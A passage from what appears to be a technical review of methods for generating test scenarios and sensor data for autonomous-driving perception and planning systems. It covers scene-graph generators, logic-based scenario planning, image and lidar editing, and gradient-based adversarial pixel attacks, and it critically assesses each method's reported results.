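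In one example of a purely learned edit, a cyclist starts in the opposite lane. The network correctly moves the cyclist in front of the car at an unsafe distance, but it puts the cyclist both in the car's lane and on the pavement. Drayson and colleagues interpret this as two plausible corner cases in one graph, which is generous because a simulator can put the cyclist in only one of those places. A rule that every road user is on exactly one surface would have caught the error.

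The researchers then let five driving systems loose on the generated scenarios. The systems collided in 38% to 63% of them and got through without incident in only 21% to 24%. There are several reasons to be careful with these figures:

- They fit a very small number of scenarios. The rates for the four systems that come with CARLA are all whole numbers out of 29, and those for the fifth, Learning by Cheating, are close to whole numbers out of 19.
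- The other road users aim for a spot 1.5 metres from the car, and any distance below 1.5 metres counts as a near-miss. The method thus comes close to producing near-misses by construction.
- On motorways, a car that refuses to set off because another vehicle is too close counts as having made an unsafe maneuver. This category accounts for about a third of the results for three of the systems.
- There is no comparison with the original scripted scenarios, so the figures do not show that the network's edits made anything harder.

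### Relations on request

*CC-SGG* learned from a small set of simulated scenes, as some of the same researchers later acknowledged. In *GraphSCENE*, Panagiotaki, Pramatarov and colleagues (2024) therefore used real recordings from ROAD, an annotated dataset of drives through Oxford. They extracted 6,771 graphs, each covering five frames, or a little under two seconds.

A GraphSCENE user specifies road users, an action for the car (such as turning left) and a level of danger. The program looks up how such road users were positioned relative to lanes, pavements and junctions in a real recording. The network then predicts only how the car relates to everything else in each of the five frames. When two relations exclude each other, such as moving towards the car and moving away from it, the program keeps the more probable one, which is the kind of rule the cyclist example needed.

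The levels of danger are "near collision" for anything within 5 metres of the car, "near" for 5 to 10 metres, and "visible" beyond that. The closest road user determines the level for the whole sequence. A car waiting at a crossing while a pedestrian walks past its bonnet is therefore in a near collision. The distances are also rough, because they come from a network that estimates relative depth from single images.

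Panagiotaki and colleagues compared their network with *CC-SGG*, an adapted version of an existing graph generator called GRAN, and the language model GPT-4. They gave GPT-4 the ontology, the existing relations and an example answer. F1 combines precision and recall in one score. The last row shows a discarded variant of their network, which scored the same as a program that accepts every relation it is given.

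| Method | F1 | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSCENE | 0.706 | 0.777 | 0.623 | 0.859 |
| Adapted GRAN | 0.647 | 0.752 | 0.663 | 0.704 |
| Adapted CC-SGG | 0.583 | 0.801 | 0.729 | 0.510 |
| GPT-4 | 0.218 | 0.436 | 0.212 | 0.262 |
| Accept everything | 0.518 | 0.380 | 0.380 | 1.000 |

The last row shows that accepting everything already achieves an F1 of 0.518, so GraphSCENE's 0.706 is less impressive than it sounds, though it still leads. More than a third of the relations it proposes are absent from the recording, and *CC-SGG* has better accuracy and precision. However, a request such as "a cyclist, turning left, near" has many good answers, and the test accepts only the one that happened in Oxford, so some of the supposed errors may be plausible scenes.

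The researchers also ran three of CARLA's built-in driving agents through 30 scenarios each, spread evenly over the levels of danger. The simulation ended at the level the user had requested in 60% to 80% of the "visible" and "near" scenarios but in only 40% to 50% of the near collisions. Panagiotaki and colleagues suggest that the agents avoid collisions because CARLA tells them exactly where everybody is. The agents therefore do not have to recognise a cyclist in an image, so the test cannot measure perception.

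### From a written specification to a drivable plan

In the scene generator of Bozzato and colleagues, the logic solver clingo could add a child to a scene but not move one. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) presents RoadLogic, an open-source tool that uses clingo to plan movement.

Its input is a specification in OpenSCENARIO DSL, a newer language that has little in common with the older format except the name. The older format lists what each vehicle does step by step. The newer one only states what must be true at certain moments, and many different simulations can satisfy it. For an overtaking maneuver, the specification says roughly this:

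- At the start, car v1 is 10 to 20 metres behind car v2 in the same lane.
- Later, v1 is in a lane to the left of v2.
- Then v1 is 1 to 10 metres ahead of v2.
- At the end, v1 is 5 to 10 metres ahead of v2 in the same lane.

RoadLogic first translates these statements into an automaton, a diagram of stages in which each arrow carries a condition for moving on. It then turns the conditions into logical rules. In simplified notation, with lanes numbered from the left, the condition that v1 is left of v2 becomes:

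```
goal1(T) :- lane(v1,L1,T), lane(v2,L2,T), L1 < L2.
```

RoadLogic divides the road into cells one metre long and one lane wide, and time into steps of, for example, one second. At each step, the solver chooses one change of speed for each vehicle and either keeps it in its lane or moves it over by one. Further rules forbid collisions, stopping, leaving the road and changing lanes twice in quick succession. Because the length of the maneuver isn't known in advance, the solver looks for a short plan first, then adds time steps one at a time until all the conditions can be met in order.

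Suppose that v1 drives at 10 metres per second and v2 at 5, and ignore acceleration. A valid plan is then:

| Time | v1 | v2 | Condition met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m, middle lane | 12 m, middle lane | v1 is 10 to 20 m behind, same lane |
| 1 s | 10 m, left lane | 17 m, middle lane | v1 is to the left |
| 2 s | 20 m, left lane | 22 m, middle lane | |
| 3 s | 30 m, left lane | 27 m, middle lane | v1 is 1 to 10 m ahead |
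| 4 s | 40 m, middle lane | 32 m, middle lane | v1 is 5 to 10 m ahead, same lane |

A real car can't jump from lane to lane like this, so RoadLogic passes the positions as waypoints to FrenetiX, a motion planner that looks for smooth paths a vehicle can physically drive. The simulation runs in CommonRoad, a framework for testing motion planners. Afterwards, a monitor compares the recorded movements with the automaton. If they violate the specification, RoadLogic rejects the run and makes a new plan.

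Bartocci and colleagues tested RoadLogic on seven specifications: car-following, a lane change, avoiding a parked vehicle, and four versions of overtaking. They first generated ten simulations for each, and all 70 satisfied their specification. For most specifications, the whole process took minutes. Simulation took most of that time, except in the overtaking version where the slower car has to stay in its lane. That version needs a longer plan, so the solver became the bottleneck.

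These 70 simulations varied little because the solver tends to produce a new plan by changing the last step of the previous one. The researchers therefore drew starting distances and other values at random and generated 50 simulations per specification. This increased the variety considerably, but generation took longer and success was no longer guaranteed. Some runs broke the specification and others timed out, especially for the version that had already been slow.

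The monitor can check only the conditions in the specification. In one simulation, v1 started behind v2 in the middle lane, was later to its left, and finished ahead of it. But v2 had moved into the left lane, so v1 never returned to the middle. The simulation met every condition but did not show the overtaking maneuver the researchers intended, so they added a condition that v2 must keep its lane.

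RoadLogic is not yet ready for perception tests. It handles a few vehicles on motorway-like roads, and support for other road networks is future work. It outputs paths but no camera images. The group plans to connect it to the CARLA simulator, and *Compiling OpenSCENARIO 2.1 for Scenario-Based Testing in CARLA* (2026) already describes a compiler from the same language to CARLA.

### Supplied, checked and learned knowledge

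The methods differ in how much they leave to people, to rules and to training:

| Method | Who supplies the knowledge | What rules check | What a network learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master ontology | The designer, down to each number | The structure of the scenario file | Nothing |
| CC-SGG | The writers of the scripted crashes and near-misses | Which relations can link which objects | Which relations make a scene dangerous |
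| GraphSCENE | Recorded drives and the user's request | The same, and that relations do not exclude each other | How the car relates to everything else |
| RoadLogic | The writer of the specification and the authors of the driving rules | The plan and the finished simulation | Nothing |

RoadLogic offers the firmest guarantee because it checks the simulation that actually ran. The master ontology checks only the file, and the two networks check only the graph, even though converting the graph to a CARLA scene can change a cyclist's position. The advantage of learning is that GraphSCENE starts from real arrangements of people and vehicles, so nobody had to write down why they were plausible. The approaches could be combined, with a network proposing a scene and a monitor checking the simulation, but the combination would still need a perception system at the end, which none of these experiments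 measured.

### Language models as scene writers

A language model could take over some of the designer's work by turning an ordinary sentence into a scene description. In the GraphSCENE experiment, GPT-4 reached an F1 of only 0.218, less than half the score that accepting every relation would have earned. But GPT-4 dates from 2023 and was compared with networks trained on recordings from the same dataset, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do.

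Other researchers have had language models write code in Scenic, a programming language for describing driving scenes with random variation. *David vs. Goliath* (2025), which compares large and small language models on this task, also reviews earlier attempts. In one attempt with 100 test cases, only 9% of the scripts compiled when the model received no examples, compared with about 80% when it received examples and 90% when it was also instructed to reason step by step. Considerably fewer scripts produced a valid simulation in CARLA. Having the model write less code can reduce such errors. ChatScene, also covered in the review, splits a description into behaviour, geometry and starting positions, finds a ready-made piece of code for each, and combines the pieces.

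*PlannerForge* (2026), which generates scenarios for testing motion planners, goes further in this direction. Its language model only turns the user's request into a form listing the location, road types, traffic density, number of each kind of vehicle and duration. It later helps choose the vehicle under test. Conventional programs build the map and compute the movements, so the model cannot introduce a junction that doesn't exist or a car that turns on the spot.

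If the model leaves a field empty or enters something invalid, *PlannerForge* inserts a default value or reports an error. *PlannerForge* lists a misread location and the wrong traffic density among the mistakes that this check catches, but it can only catch entries that the form does not allow. If a user asks for light traffic and the model enters "high", the form is valid and the simulation runs, but the scene is wrong. The compilation rates for Scenic have the same weakness, because a script can compile and run without showing what the user requested. Catching these mistakes requires comparing the finished simulation with the request, as RoadLogic's monitor does for a formal specification. If a language model also writes that specification, it may make the same mistake twice.

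## Editing recordings and generating camera and lidar data

To avoid the simulation-to-reality gap that comes with CARLA, several research groups start from a real recording and change only the part that should make the scene hard. They must also update the labels. Otherwise, if a program adds a car to a photograph, a network that correctly finds the new car fails the test.

### Changing the image and the answer together

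Woodlief and colleagues build their method around this pairing. A semantic mutation μ applies one function to the sensor input s of a test case and another to its interpretation i:

μ(s, i) = (μₛ(s), μᵢ(i)) = (s′, i′)

For an added car, μₛ puts the car's pixels into the photograph and μᵢ changes the labels of those pixels to "car". The system under test, P, passes if

P(μₛ(s)) = μᵢ(i)

within the usual small threshold. A person annotates the original photograph once, and every later edit comes with its own labels. Software testers call this metamorphic testing: they work out the correct output for a new input from its known relation to an old one.

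Satisfying the equation doesn't guarantee a usable test, so Woodlief and colleagues also require s′ to be conforming and i′ to be a valid interpretation of it. A program that edits pixels can easily violate either condition, so they restrict the edits to reduce the risk. The program adds or changes only kinds of object that the dataset labels. Each mutation has a precondition, which the program checks on the labels before it edits the image. For example, it adds a car only if the image contains a road. Any new object comes from another real photograph, not from a renderer.

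The labels also limit what the method can do. Woodlief and colleagues suspect that crashed, deformed cars are harder to recognise, but Cityscapes has no label for them, so the program cannot find one to copy. Pixel labels lack the distances and relations of a scene graph. They show which pixels belong to a car and which to a person, but not which of the two is nearer to the camera.

### Pasting a car into a photograph

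The prototype can add a car, add a pedestrian or change the colour of a car. To add a car, it goes through these steps:

1. It picks a base image that contains a road.
2. It picks a random car from another Cityscapes image. Nothing may hide part of the car, and its longest side must measure at least 100 pixels (50 for a pedestrian), so that the addition is large enough to matter.
3. It checks the perspective. The car will go to the same pixel position that it had in its own photograph, which keeps its size right if both cameras saw the road from the same angle. The program estimates the vanishing point of each image, where the parallel edges of the road seem to meet, and requires both points to lie in the same quarter of the picture.
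4. It checks the position. The lower left corner of the rectangle around the car must fall on road.
5. It checks the light. The median brightness of the car may differ by at most 5 units, or about 2% of the scale, from that of the area it will cover.
6. If the car passes, the program copies its pixels into the base image and relabels them. Otherwise it tries another car.

These checks are only rough substitutes for the physical conditions. Two vanishing points in the same quarter can still be far apart, but a finer grid would leave fewer cars to choose from and slow the search. The brightness check compares the car with its background, so it favours cars that blend in and rejects ordinary sights such as a black car on pale concrete.

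Recolouring a car is simpler because the labels stay the same. The program shifts the hue of every pixel in the car. Dark windows hardly change, but white paint has no hue to shift, so the program first darkens bright pixels and makes them more saturated. When a car is recoloured blue, its red brake lights turn blue too, which is physically possible but illegal in most places.

### Results on five networks

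Woodlief and colleagues started from 3,475 annotated Cityscapes images and removed 42 on which even the best network labelled fewer than 95% of the pixels correctly. They used the rest to make 50,000 images with each of the three mutations. They then tested all 150,000 images on the five highest-ranked networks in the Cityscapes benchmark that had public code and trained weights.

For each network, the researchers measured how far the share of correctly labelled pixels fell from the original image to the edited one. They ignored drops of less than 1 percentage point, since networks often mislabel a few pixels along the edges of objects. They classed drops of 1 to 5 points as moderate, 5 to 10 as significant, and more than 10 as extreme. For comparison, the bonnet of the recording car fills about 4.3% of each image.

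The networks produced 1,210 drops of at least 1 point, or about one in every 620 runs, on 884 different images. Added cars caused 877 of the drops, added pedestrians 280 and new colours 53. Every network had over 100 drops, at least one of them significant, and three networks had 20 extreme drops between them.

In the examples Woodlief and colleagues illustrate, the network mislabels the vehicle behind the added object. EfficientPS, one of the five networks, labels a bus as a train when an added pedestrian covers part of it, which lowers its score by 1.37 points. In the worst example, an added car hides part of a truck, and the network labels some of the truck as a building, which lowers the score by 23.3 points.

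The two networks with the best benchmark scores, NVIDIA SemSeg and EfficientPS, had the most drops, 211 and 477. Woodlief and colleagues suggest that high-scoring networks may be more brittle under certain conditions. Another possibility is that these two networks fitted the original photographs too closely. Cityscapes publishes labels only for its training and validation images, so the networks had probably learned from most of the base images before the test.

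Some important failures fall below the 1-point threshold. A Cityscapes image has about two million pixels. A pedestrian 50 pixels tall and 20 wide covers at most a thousand of them, or 0.05%. A network could miss this pedestrian completely, and the experiment would not count it as a failure. The method would be more useful for safety if it also checked whether the network had found the added object.

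The program is fast, taking about 0.6 seconds to add an object and about 0.1 to recolour a car, so it can produce all 150,000 images in under 19 hours. Fewer than 1% of the images were duplicates, and the number of significant and extreme drops was still rising at the end.

Many of the failures were false alarms, however. The three researchers inspected every image behind a drop of 5 points or more and a tenth of those behind smaller ones. They counted an image as nonconforming if any one of them thought it was. The table gives the share of inspected failures that they rejected:

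| Network | Drop of 1 to 5 points | 5 to 10 points | Over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA SemSeg | 11% | 67% | 50% |
| EfficientPS | 43% | 47% | 53% |
| DecoupleSegNet | 38% | 75% | none found |
| SDCNet | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| HRNetV2+OCR | 28% | 67% | none found |

For four of the five networks, the larger drops are less trustworthy than the moderate ones, although a developer would naturally look at the larger ones first. The zeros for SDCNet may be based on very few images. Woodlief and colleagues consider the false alarms tolerable because a person can reject a bad image in a few seconds.

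They also argue that the content of an edit matters more than its size, since recolouring a car alters as many pixels as adding it but causes far fewer failures. Another possible explanation is that an added car can be the wrong size and lack a shadow, whereas recolouring changes neither. The false-alarm rates are broken down by network, not by mutation, so they cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

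### Missing shadows and impossible overlaps

The program never draws shadows because that would require the positions of the sun and every object, which the Cityscapes labels do not contain. As a result, cars it adds to sunny streets seem to float. Some added cars are much too small for their surroundings because the perspective check was too loose. Others have bright reflections under a cloudy sky.

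In one image, the program has placed a car on top of a person walking a dog. The labels match the picture, since the pixels do show a car, but no real street could look like this. The program can't reject every overlap, because a car can hide a pedestrian behind it, and such scenes are worth testing. To reject only the impossible overlaps, it would need distances, which pixel labels don't include.

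Woodlief and colleagues tried to find bad images automatically with a discriminator, a network that learns to sort inputs into two classes. They trained it on more than 48,000 images, some from Cityscapes and some from their own program. It learned to tell the two sources apart but could not tell conforming edits from nonconforming ones. Part of the trouble was that both kinds of edit shared a class in the training data, because sorting the 24,000 edited images by hand would have been impractical. A discriminator trained this way can succeed by detecting any trace of editing, such as a hard edge, which has little to do with whether the scene could exist. They also suspect that it would need far more data at the resolution of a driving camera.

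Removing a car proved harder than adding one because the program has to generate the street behind it, a task known as inpainting. In a prototype on images from nuScenes, another public driving dataset, the car disappeared but left distortions and odd lighting that suggested where it had been. The correct labels for the generated area are also unknown. Moving a car raises a similar problem, and the best methods of the time could shift it only a few metres and rotate it only a few degrees.

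### Adding and removing objects in a point cloud

Christian, Woodlief and Elbaum (2023), in *Generating Realistic and Diverse Tests for LiDAR-Based Perception Systems*, applied the idea to lidar. They mutate recorded point clouds under conditions that should keep them realistic, and they derive the expected interpretation automatically. With more than 50,000 tests, they found errors in five lidar perception systems that could have had real consequences on the road. They report a low rate of false positives, in contrast to the image experiment, probably in part because a point cloud contains distances and a photograph does not. Sunlight and shadows also matter much less because lidar emits its own light.

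Each lidar point marks where a laser beam stopped, so an editor who adds a car must delete the points behind it that came from beams the car would have blocked. These points can cover a long stretch of road. Suppose a sensor sits 1.9 metres above the road, and the rear edge of a car's roof is 15 metres away and 1.5 metres high. A beam that just clears the roof falls 0.4 metres over those 15 metres, so it reaches the ground 71 metres from the sensor. The editor must delete all the road points in the strip between the car and that distance.

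Removing a car from a lidar recording leaves a gap, because the beams that hit the car would otherwise have continued to the road or a wall, where the recording has no points. An editor can fill the gap by estimating where the beams would have landed, or leave a car-shaped hole, which might mislead the system under test.

Changing a car's size or distance also changes how many lidar points it should have. A car at 30 metres is hit by roughly a quarter as many beams as the same car at 15 metres, so an editor cannot just move the points back. If an editor scales up a car by 20% in each direction, about 1.44 times as many beams should hit its visible surface, but stretching the old points leaves their number unchanged. Rotating an object around the sensor is safer because it keeps the distance and the visible side the same. However, this leaves a car that was driving straight ahead at an angle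 to the road, so the editor still has to check its direction against the lanes.

*Point Cloud Recombination* (Padusinski, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2025) augments real lidar data using robotic targets. Measuring a physical target removes the need to calculate how a surface reflects the laser, but it requires having the target and placing it in front of a sensor.

Many vehicles combine cameras and lidar, but Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024) observe that existing test methods mostly deal with one sensor at a time. To test a combined system, an editor has to insert the same car at the same place in both recordings. Otherwise the camera and lidar data conflict, and a failure could be due to the mismatch rather than a flaw in the system.

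### Rebuilding a recorded street

A program that has a 3D model of the recorded street can move a car without estimating the perspective. *CARLA-GS* (Huang, Ma and Ke, 2026) builds such a model with Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as a huge number of soft, coloured ellipsoids. An optimiser adjusts their positions, shapes, colours and transparency until views rendered from the recorded camera positions match the photographs. *CARLA-GS* uses a version called Street Gaussians that keeps each vehicle separate from the background.

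A car's cameras see a street from only a few positions, so the reconstructed surfaces tend to come out bumpy. To smooth them, Huang and colleagues add penalties to the optimisation. One of them is

L = (1/N) Σ min(sᵢ₁, sᵢ₂, sᵢ₃)

where N is the number of ellipsoids and the three values of s describe the size of ellipsoid i along its three axes. The penalty shrinks the smallest of the three, which flattens each ellipsoid into a disc that can lie along a surface. Other penalties compare the direction in which a surface faces with an estimate from a depth network. Together they reduced one measure of the error in surface direction from 0.682 to 0.350. The match with the photographs became slightly worse, falling from 29.7 to 29.0 decibels on a scale where higher is better.

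A corner case then comes about as follows:

1. A language model, ChatGPT-5.2, receives the recent positions, speeds and headings of all vehicles and a type of dangerous behaviour, such as sudden braking, cutting in or drifting out of the lane. It chooses a vehicle and one of four zones around the recording car where the two should meet.
2. In a second step, the language model writes a series of timed waypoints that ends in that zone.
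3. A controller in CARLA drives a simulated vehicle along the waypoints, so that the motion obeys the simulator's physics.
4. The program moves the ellipsoids of the chosen vehicle along the resulting path and renders the view of the recording car's cameras.
5. If the cameras saw too little of the vehicle, its surface may tear when it turns. The program can then replace it with a model built from close-up frames by SAM 3D, a network that reconstructs objects from photographs.

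Huang and colleagues made 85 scenarios from eight sequences in the Waymo Open Dataset, the company's public collection of recorded drives. They compared the language model with fixed rules and with random changes to the vehicle's path:

| Source of the path | Reaches the chosen zone | Less than 1 second from a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 13.8% | 61.3% |
| Random changes | 6.3% | 73.8% |
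| Language model | 43.8% | 92.5% |

The last column makes the method look more reliable than it is. Random changes already reach 73.8% there, so coming within a second of a collision is not difficult in these scenes. The researchers inspected the language model's outputs by hand and found only 29.4% valid, which would be 25 of the 85. Running the paths through CARLA made them smoother, lowering the peak sideways acceleration (the 95th percentile) from 2.66 to 2.02 m/s², but the share of uncomfortable motion hardly changed, from 9.62% to 9.39%.

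The simulation program sets each vehicle's position in every frame, so it can calculate a labeled box around the vehicle. The recording supplies the labels for everything that did not move. The image can still differ from these labels. If the reconstruction has stored a car's shadow as part of the road, the shadow stays behind when the car moves away. A replacement model may be longer or shorter than the original vehicle. Where a car's surface tears, the image shows only fragments of the car, but the label still describes a complete one.

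Scores like the 29 decibels do not reveal such faults, because they compare the rendering with photographs, and no photograph exists of a simulated cut-in. Running a perception system on the videos would be more informative, but Huang and colleagues leave tests on downstream tasks to future work. Computing time should not prevent such tests, since reconstruction takes about two hours for 100 frames from three cameras on one graphics card, and each further scenario then takes roughly two minutes.

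### Generating the scene from its description

Other models synthesise a driving scene from text, a layout or a geometric description. They could supply the images that the scene generator of Bozzato and colleagues lacks. A tester writes or edits the description, and the model produces matching sensor data. The description already contains the labels, so it serves as the expected interpretation of that data.

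Generated data is reliable for testing only if the model follows the description everywhere. Woodlief and colleagues considered networks that turn a map of pixel labels into a photograph but decided against them, partly because the map leaves some regions unspecified and the network can fill these with arbitrary content. If it adds something that looks like a parked van, a perception system that reports the van loses points because the labels don't include it. Huang and colleagues see a similar risk in diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step. Such models may invent structures and have trouble keeping the geometry consistent. In a video, a van labelled as 12 metres ahead might change shape between frames or appear in a slightly different position in each camera.

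*LidarDM* (Zyrianov, Che and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these problems by generating a 3D world and then simulating what a lidar would measure as the scene unfolds. A diffusion model turns a coarse layout into a street, and existing object generators add the moving road users. All the scans come from the same world, so a wall does not move from one scan to the next. Because the program places the road users itself, it can label them in every scan.

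Even so, the labels are accurate only where the generated shapes match the layout. A coarse layout does not determine the outline of every hedge, and a poorly formed car is still labelled "car". The simulated sensor also introduces differences from real lidar, and *Towards Zero Domain Gap* (Manivasagam, 2023) lists wrong surface materials, stray points and beams that return more than one echo among them.

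### Paired real and edited scenes

The *ExceptionDrive* benchmark of Luo and colleagues pairs real nuScenes scenes with copies in which a generative editor has added a hazard, such as a collapsed road surface or a pedestrian emerging from behind an obstacle. Everything else should stay the same, so any difference in a driving system's response should come from the hazard.

Luo and colleagues defined 21 kinds of hazard and combined each with 850 nuScenes scenes, which gave 17,850 possible edits. The next steps reduced this number considerably:

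1. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, judged whether each hazard suited the scene. It kept 3,446 combinations.
2. For each of these, the model chose the camera views to edit and a location for the hazard, and wrote an instruction for every view.
3. An image editor carried out the instructions. It also received general orders to preserve the road, the light, the weather and the other traffic.
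4. A vision-language model reviewed the results for correctness, plausibility and agreement between the cameras, and people inspected the low-scoring edits and a sample of the others. This left 3,181 pairs.
5. A network called BEVFormer located each hazard on the ground as a four-cornered region. For a hazard such as a broken traffic rule, the region marks where the car must not go.

People inspected a random sample of 168 approved edits and passed 163 of them (97%). If the sample is representative, about 95 of the 3,181 pairs are faulty. Another 9,259 pairs, most of which never went through the screening, form an auxiliary set that the researchers did not use for scoring.

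The hazard creates a problem for the expected answer, because the path that the human driver took may now lead straight through it. Luo and colleagues therefore score the planned path by its distance from the hazard region:

HCC = (1/N) Σ (1 − uᵢ) · min(dᵢ / d_safe, 1)

HCC stands for hazard clearance compliance. For each scene i, uᵢ is 1 if the car would enter the region and 0 otherwise, dᵢ is the car's smallest distance from the region, and d_safe is the required distance. If d_safe is 1 metre, a car that passes at 0.6 metres scores 0.6, one that passes at 3 metres scores 1, and one that enters the region scores 0.

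The seven driving systems in the experiment did badly. The best, ST-P3, had an HCC of 21.03% and entered the region in 78.11% of the scenes. The worst, DrivoR, had an HCC of 4.86% and entered the region in 92.13%. Faulty edits cannot explain such high entry rates if only about 3% of the pairs are faulty. Errors in the regions are a more serious concern, because a perception network drew the regions and a shift of a metre can decide whether a path counts as safe. Luo and colleagues checked each region against the camera views and the intended location, but the 97% figure concerns the edits and is little help in judging how many metres off the regions might be.

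The scores do not separate perception errors from planning errors. A system may enter the region because it missed the hazard, or because it recognised the hazard and chose a bad path. A further experiment gives some evidence that poor recognition is part of the problem. The researchers asked a small vision-language model to pick one of five driving strategies, and it picked an acceptable one in 51.86% of cases. When a second model first gave it a structured description of the hazard, the rate rose to 70.71%.

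To test perception directly, an engineer could run a detector on both images of a pair and check that its output changes only where the hazard is. The ground region would be enough for this check, but a test of pixel labels would also need the hazard's outline, which the editor does not provide. A system that uses lidar would also need an edited point cloud, because the original still shows an empty road there.

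### When the labels and the image disagree

Labels are less certain when a generative model draws an edit than when the edit is copied from a photograph. When Woodlief's program adds a car, a human annotator has already traced the car's outline, whereas an instruction such as "add a pedestrian on the left" specifies only what the picture should contain. *How Multi-Modal LLMs Reshape Visual Deep Learning Testing?* (2024) sets three requirements for generated edits: the intended change must happen (alignment), everything else must stay the same (faithfulness), and the result must look like something that occurs in reality (validity).

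The consequences of a failed edit depend on the kind of test. If the editor fails to rotate the image, the system under test passes easily, and the engineer wrongly concludes that it can cope with rotation. If the editor fails to add a pedestrian, the labels contain a person who is missing from the image, and the system is marked wrong for correctly detecting nobody there. An editor that changes too much usually causes false alarms as well. For example, it may add the pedestrian correctly but erase a distant cyclist who is still in the labels.

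How much this matters depends on how good the system under test is. Let f be the share of faulty tests and r the share of sound tests that the system really fails. If it also fails every faulty test, the share of false alarms among its failures is

f / (f + (1 − f) · r)

If 3% of the tests are faulty, as in the sample from *ExceptionDrive*, and a system fails 80% of the sound ones, fewer than 4% of its failures are false alarms. If it fails only 1% of the sound tests, about 76% of its failures are false alarms. Images that are good enough to expose a weak system can therefore be nearly useless for measuring a strong one. This also helps explain the high false-alarm rates in the Cityscapes experiment, where the networks failed so rarely that a few bad images could account for a large share of the failures.

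Inspecting every failure by hand takes little effort and removes these false alarms. An engineer also has to inspect a sample of the passes, since the system may have passed some tests only because the edit never took place.

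## Changing pixels until the system fails

Pixel perturbations avoid many of the labelling problems of edited scenes because they leave the content of the scene unchanged. In the notation of Woodlief and colleagues, the sensor input s becomes s + δ while the interpretation i stays the same. The change δ can come from a search for the most harmful change to a particular network, or from a filter that imitates noise, blur or bad weather regardless of the network.

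### Following the gradient

A network learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how far its answer is from the correct one. The training program calculates the gradient of the loss, meaning how much the loss would change if each of the network's weights changed slightly, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. A tester can instead keep the weights fixed and calculate the gradient for the image, which shows how to change each pixel value to make the answer worse.

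Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this gradient to build a harmful image in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL has one number for each pixel value. The sign function keeps only whether each number is positive or negative, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same small amount ε.

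Suppose the gradient for three image values is 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1, and ε is 0.03. The step raises the first and third values by 0.03 and lowers the second by 0.03, which increases the loss by about 0.03 × (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.024. That increase is small, but a camera image has millions of values, and the change to each one adds to the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues show this with a linear model. If the model has n weights of average size m, the step changes its output by εmn, which grows with the size of the image even though no value moves by more than ε. In their best-known example, an ε of 0.007 changes the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gives an image, and people can't see the change to the image.

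One step is only accurate if the loss rises in a nearly straight line. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the task more generally. The tester first defines a set S of allowed changes, then looks for the δ in S with the highest loss L(θ, x + δ, y). The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps:

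xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

1. The program starts at the original image or at a random point within the allowed set.
2. It calculates the gradient at the current image and moves every value by a small step α.
3. If a value is now further than ε from the original, the program sets it back to the limit. The symbol Π stands for this projection.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the network fails or a fixed number of steps is up.

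With a limit of ε = 8/255 and a step size of α = 2/255, a pixel value that keeps moving in one direction reaches the limit after four steps. After that, the program can only improve the image by changing the direction in which other values move.

The search could get stuck at a harmless image. Mądry and colleagues checked this on small pictures of digits and everyday objects by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points for each of several pictures. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no other method that uses only gradients will find images with much higher loss. The test covered only those pictures, and it doesn't rule out a rare, much more harmful change that the search never reached.

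### What pixel distance misses

The method needs no new labels because it assumes that a small change doesn't alter the correct answer. Goodfellow and colleagues describe this as copying the label from a nearby point. Mądry and colleagues choose S, the set of allowed changes, to capture which images look alike to people, and they call for better ways to describe this similarity than a limit on how much each pixel value can change. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that a larger limit ε makes an attack more likely to succeed but can also make it more visible.

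Two measures of size are common. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single value. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. In a colour image of 2048 by 1024 pixels, the size of those in Cityscapes, there are 6,291,456 values. With values from 0 to 1, some changes compare as follows:

| Change | Maximum norm | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Every value by 1/255 | 0.004 | 9.8 |
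| Every value by 8/255 | 0.031 | 79 |
| A patch of 50 by 100 pixels by 0.5 per value | 0.5 | 61 |
| Every value raised by 0.1 | 0.1 | 251 |

The second row is faint noise over the whole picture, at a Euclidean distance of √6,291,456 × 8/255 ≈ 79 from the original. The third is a change large enough to draw a pedestrian, at a distance of √15,000 × 0.5 ≈ 61. The image with the extra pedestrian is closer to the original, so any Euclidean limit that allows the noise also allows the pedestrian, even though adding a pedestrian makes the original labels wrong.

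The maximum norm separates these two changes, which is one reason to prefer it. But it also rules out some harmless changes, such as a slightly brighter image or a single dead pixel, and it can allow harmful ones. At night or in fog, a pedestrian in dark clothing may differ from the background by fewer than 8 of the 255 brightness steps, so a change within the limit can erase the pedestrian. The network would then be right to report an empty road, but the test would count this as a failure. The assumption about labels is therefore least safe in low-contrast scenes, which include many of the corner cases testers care about.

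### Attacking every pixel of a street image

A classifier gives one answer per image, but software that labels every pixel gives about two million for a Cityscapes image, and an attack has to change as many of them as possible. The obvious approach is to average the loss over all N pixels:

L = (1/N) Σ −log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class at pixel i. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, explain why this works badly. The loss of a pixel keeps growing as pᵢ approaches zero, so the attack spends much of its effort on pixels that the network already gets wrong.

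With the ordinary loss, the gradient at the network's output for each pixel is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. A mislabeled pixel with p = 0.01 therefore gets about ten times as much weight as a correctly labeled pixel with p = 0.9. Matyasko and colleagues multiply the gradient by p^(1−q), where q is adjustable. With q = 0, the weights become 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.01 for the mislabeled pixel and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the correctly labeled one, which now gets about nine times as much weight. No single q worked best everywhere, so their attack starts at q = −2 and ends at q = 1, which is the ordinary loss.

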